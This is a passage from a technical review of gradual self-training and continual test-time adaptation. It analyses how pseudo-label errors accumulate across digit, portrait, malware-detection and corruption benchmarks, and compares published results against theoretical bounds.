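The same method did much worse when Kumar and colleagues continued the portraits chain to later years. They used 20,000 intermediate images over 10 rounds and tested on the next 2,000. Accuracy fell to 60.6%, only slightly above target-only self-training (56.5%) and pooled self-training (57.4%).

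The error was 16.2% after 7 rounds and 39.4% after 10. If it started at 2%, it grew by a factor of 1.35 per round over both the first seven rounds and the last three. A constant increase fits poorly, because the error rose by about 2 points per round at first and almost 8 later. At the same growth factor, one more round would take the error past 50%.

This is the closest any of these chains comes to exponential growth, but the evidence is weak because the curve is based on an assumed starting error and the results of two separate experiments with different targets. The same numbers could also have appeared if the photographs changed faster in the later years. Even so, the chain was useful after 7 rounds, while the 2020 bound guarantees usefulness for at most 4 rounds from a starting loss of 2%.

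### Gradual mixing does not help

Kumar and colleagues tested a chain that gradually replaced upright digits with fully rotated ones. Self-training along the chain reached 33.5% accuracy, against 33.0% for self-training directly on the target. Consecutive domains in this chain are close in W-1 distance but far apart in W-infinity distance. Counting the wrong pseudo-labels shows how self-training fails on it.

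The unadapted classifier gets about 68% of the fully rotated digits wrong. These digits make up 5% of the images in the first domain, so about 3.4% of all pseudo-labels there are wrong because of them. If self-training corrects nothing, the share of wrong pseudo-labels from these digits rises to 34% in the tenth domain and 68% in the last. The measured accuracy is close to this calculation.

### The number of intermediate domains

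Wang and colleagues tested how the number of steps T affects the error on four datasets. Two were sets of handwritten digits, one rotated by up to 60 degrees and the other made steadily brighter. The third was the yearbook portraits, this time with a target from 2010 to 2013. The fourth was a table of map data for predicting forest type, with locations sorted by distance from water. For each of three sample sizes n, they varied T and averaged 20 runs. As T grew, the error on the target first fell and then rose.

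They take this to confirm their theory, which predicts a best number of steps. The support is weak, because their additive bound never falls as T grows along a fixed path. The older exponential bound can fall and then rise if the chain starts with steps close to the largest size allowed. The experiment also held n fixed, so a longer chain had more unlabelled data in total, which could account for part of the initial improvement.

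The later rise in error is consistent with both bounds. The additive bound is closer to the likely size of this rise, since chains of 20 to 42 rounds can still produce accurate classifiers, but being closer in size does not confirm the proof.

He and colleagues tested gradual self-training on short chains, with zero to four real intermediate domains, so the longest had five rounds.

| Intermediate domains | Digits rotated 45 degrees | Brightened digits | Portraits | Forest types |
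|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.3% | 40.5% | 73.3% | 63.0% |
| 1 | 56.3% | 54.2% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| 2 | 61.6% | 67.6% | 77.0% | 66.9% |
| 3 | 66.3% | 73.9% | 80.7% | 66.9% |
| 4 | 75.5% | 77.4% | 82.0% | 67.7% |

Accuracy rose or held steady with every added domain. On the rotated digits, adding the fourth domain reduced the rotation between neighboring domains from about 11 degrees to 9 and still raised accuracy by 9 points. The chain on this task was still coarse enough that the benefit of smaller steps outweighed the accumulated pseudo-label errors.

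### Newer methods on the same benchmarks

A better training rule can reduce the number of intermediate domains needed. In *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, each round trains on two neighbouring domains at once and gradually shifts the weight from the older one to the newer one. The network also refreshes its pseudo-labels after each small batch. On digits rotated by 45 degrees, without extra weighting steps, accuracy was 81.5% with no intermediate domain, 95.9% with one, and only one percentage point higher with four.

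The paper's best results are 97.6% on these digits and 87.1% on the portraits, compared with 83.8% and 82.6% for ordinary gradual self-training. But these baseline figures are identical to those Kumar and colleagues reported in 2020 using a harder version of the digits task, with rotations of up to 60 degrees, so the size of the improvement on the digits is uncertain.

*Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* instead generates its intermediate domains with a learned map that moves source examples towards the target in stages. It reports 86.4% on the portraits, 72.1% on digits rotated by 45 degrees and 51.0% on digits rotated by 60 degrees. These are the highest figures in its comparison, but 51.0% is far below the 87.9% that plain gradual self-training reached in 2020 with 21 rounds of real images.

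The two papers' digit results are not comparable, because the flow-based study gave every method compressed features instead of images. With those features, dynamic weighting reached 60.3% at 45 degrees, 37 points below the figure in its own paper. The methods differed much less from one another, with gradual self-training reaching 59.2% with four intermediate domains and the unadapted classifier reaching 58.4%.

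On the portraits, results vary less across papers, and accuracy has risen slowly, from 83.8% in 2020 to about 87%. However, these benchmarks use short chains, and a method that does better over five rounds may not do better over fifty.

### Monthly updates for malware detectors

Malware detection provides a longer chain with real drift. Ordinary software keeps changing, and attackers keep changing their programs to avoid detection, so there is no reason to expect small, steady steps.

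*ADAPT* tests a pseudo-labelling method that updates a malware detector every month. In the longest test, the researchers trained the detector on labelled Android apps from 2012, tuned it on the first half of 2013, and tested it over the next 66 months, to the end of 2018. A second test covered 18 months in 2020 and 2021. The table uses the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught. Accuracy would be misleading because only about 7% of the apps in the long test are malware.

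| Test | Model | Never updated | Updated with pseudo-labels | Updated with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2018 | Neural network | 57.0 | 76.8 | 89.0 |
| 2020 to 2021 | Boosted decision trees | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |

Pseudo-labels closed 62% of the gap between not updating the network and updating it with true labels in the first test, and 52% in the second. In the longer test, the share of malware that the network missed fell from 49.9% to 29.4% with pseudo-labels, versus 14.4% with true labels. So self-training can remain useful for dozens of rounds on real data, but it falls well short of training with true labels.

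The method differs from basic gradual self-training in ways that probably matter. It keeps the original labelled apps in the training set every month and accepts only confident pseudo-labels, with an adjustable threshold for each class. It also trains on altered and blended copies of the examples, which discourages overconfidence. The old labels cannot correct a mistake about a new kind of malware, but they prevent the pseudo-labels from completely redefining the two classes.

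Two of the competing methods did not keep the original data, and both failed badly on some datasets. One, an adaptive random forest, had an F1 score of 29.7 on PDF files, where detectors that were never updated scored above 97. On a set of Windows programs, it flagged 91.8% of the harmless files as malware. The methods differ in other ways, so the missing labels may not be the only cause.

Old labels alone are not enough either. Another method, Insomnia, kept them, but its performance on the Android apps dropped sharply after about two years of testing, or some 24 monthly updates. *ADAPT* also describes DroidEvolver, an earlier detector that relied on pseudo-labels after its initial training. Its performance dropped suddenly and severely when later researchers tested it with a realistic proportion of malware. The 2020 theorem assumes that class proportions stay fixed, and this case shows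 how much they can matter in practice.

### Collapse in continual adaptation

Continual test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on each small batch of unlabelled inputs as it arrives. A common version, TENT, makes the model more confident by minimizing the entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. TENT resembles self-training with the unlabelled loss U, and both can make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

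*Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* compares methods on fifteen kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, in a task with 100 classes. One baseline only recomputes the network's normalization statistics on the new images, without learning from its own predictions. Comparing the continual version of TENT with this baseline shows how much error comes from such learning rather than from the difficulty of each corruption. The table gives error rates for five of the fifteen corruptions.

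| Place in the sequence | Corruption | Unadapted | Normalization only | Continual TENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 42.1% | 37.2% |
| 4 | Defocus blur | 29.3% | 27.6% | 37.9% |
| 8 | Snow | 39.5% | 34.9% | 58.4% |
| 12 | Contrast | 55.1% | 30.3% | 82.3% |
| 15 | JPEG compression | 41.2% | 41.2% | 90.4% |

TENT begins with the lowest error of the three, but by the fourth corruption it is worse than the unadapted model, and from the sixth onwards it never has the lowest error. Its excess error over the normalization baseline rises from 10 points at the fourth corruption to 52 at the twelfth, or about 5 points per corruption. This growth is closer to linear than exponential, but it is still enough to make the classifier useless.

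On a similar task with only 10 classes, TENT's average error over the same corruptions was 20.7%, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted model. Success over fifteen corruptions on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a method will succeed over a longer run on a harder one.

This setting violates several assumptions of the theorems. A change from noise to blur is abrupt, so there is no reason to expect each example to move by less than 1/R. The updates use small batches and an unlabelled objective instead of the ramp loss on hard pseudo-labels. The collapse therefore does not contradict any of the bounds, but it shows what can happen when their assumptions do not hold.

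Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) had already found the same problem in *RDumb*, which tested adaptation methods on much longer streams of gradually changing image corruptions. All but one of the existing methods, including some designed to avoid collapse, eventually did worse than the unadapted model. A simple alternative, which adapts the model but periodically resets it to its original state, did at least as well as the best of them.

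A reset turns one long chain into many short ones, so errors have less time to accumulate. Resets work when the original model is still a reasonable starting point for the current data, as with photographs that pass through different kinds of corruption. They would not work on the rotated digits, because a reset at 60 degrees would restore a classifier that is right only 32% of the time. Gradual self-training is most valuable in cases like this, where the data move far from the source.

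In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) studied streams in which the same conditions keep returning. Existing methods could get worse on conditions they had already adapted to, so the total distance from the source cannot fully explain the decline. The paper's own method monitors how far the model has diverged from its original state and adapts more cautiously as that divergence grows.

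Stopping early is another way to limit the damage. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) repeatedly pseudo-label speech recordings for emotion or emphasis, using data that does not drift. They keep the hand-labelled recordings in every round and measure pseudo-label accuracy on a separate labelled set. They then train a new model from scratch on the labels from the best round. In their tests, repeated labelling can improve on a single pass. On a drifting chain, the same stopping rule would need fresh labels from the current domain.

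### Self-training on steadily harder problems

A chain can also run from easy problems to hard ones. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025) train small language models on problems with known answers, such as short additions. Each model then answers slightly harder problems, trains on its own answers, and moves on to the next level of difficulty. In one case, this process extended a model's addition from 10-digit to 100-digit numbers with no sign of levelling off.

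Going from 10 digits to 100 by adding one digit per round would take 90 rounds. If the error doubled each round, it would have to start below one in 10^27 to stay under 100% at the end. Errors clearly don't have to multiply at the rate in the 2020 bound.

Filtering is an important part of the method. One filter removes answers that are suspiciously short, and another keeps only answers on which several separately trained models agree. In some tasks, filtering made the range of problems the model could solve grow exponentially over the rounds. Without enough filtering, small inaccuracies can build up in the training data until performance collapses, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche.

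Arithmetic is unusually favourable for this kind of chain. The procedure for adding 10-digit numbers also works for 11-digit numbers. A long addition has many possible wrong answers, so independently trained models are less likely to agree on one. In the doubling example, by contrast, all the wrong pseudo-labels are the same and fall on a single group of points, so a vote among similar classifiers would confirm them.

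The theorems do not apply directly here. The model outputs a sequence of digits instead of one of two labels, and a small distance between inputs has no clear meaning when problems differ in length. The training set also keeps the original problems with their correct answers. The closest link to the theory is alpha*, which would be 0 if an allowed model could learn the addition rule perfectly. The model can still fail if it learns a shortcut that works only for the lengths it has seen. Agreement between models would not reveal that failure if they had all learned the same shortcut.
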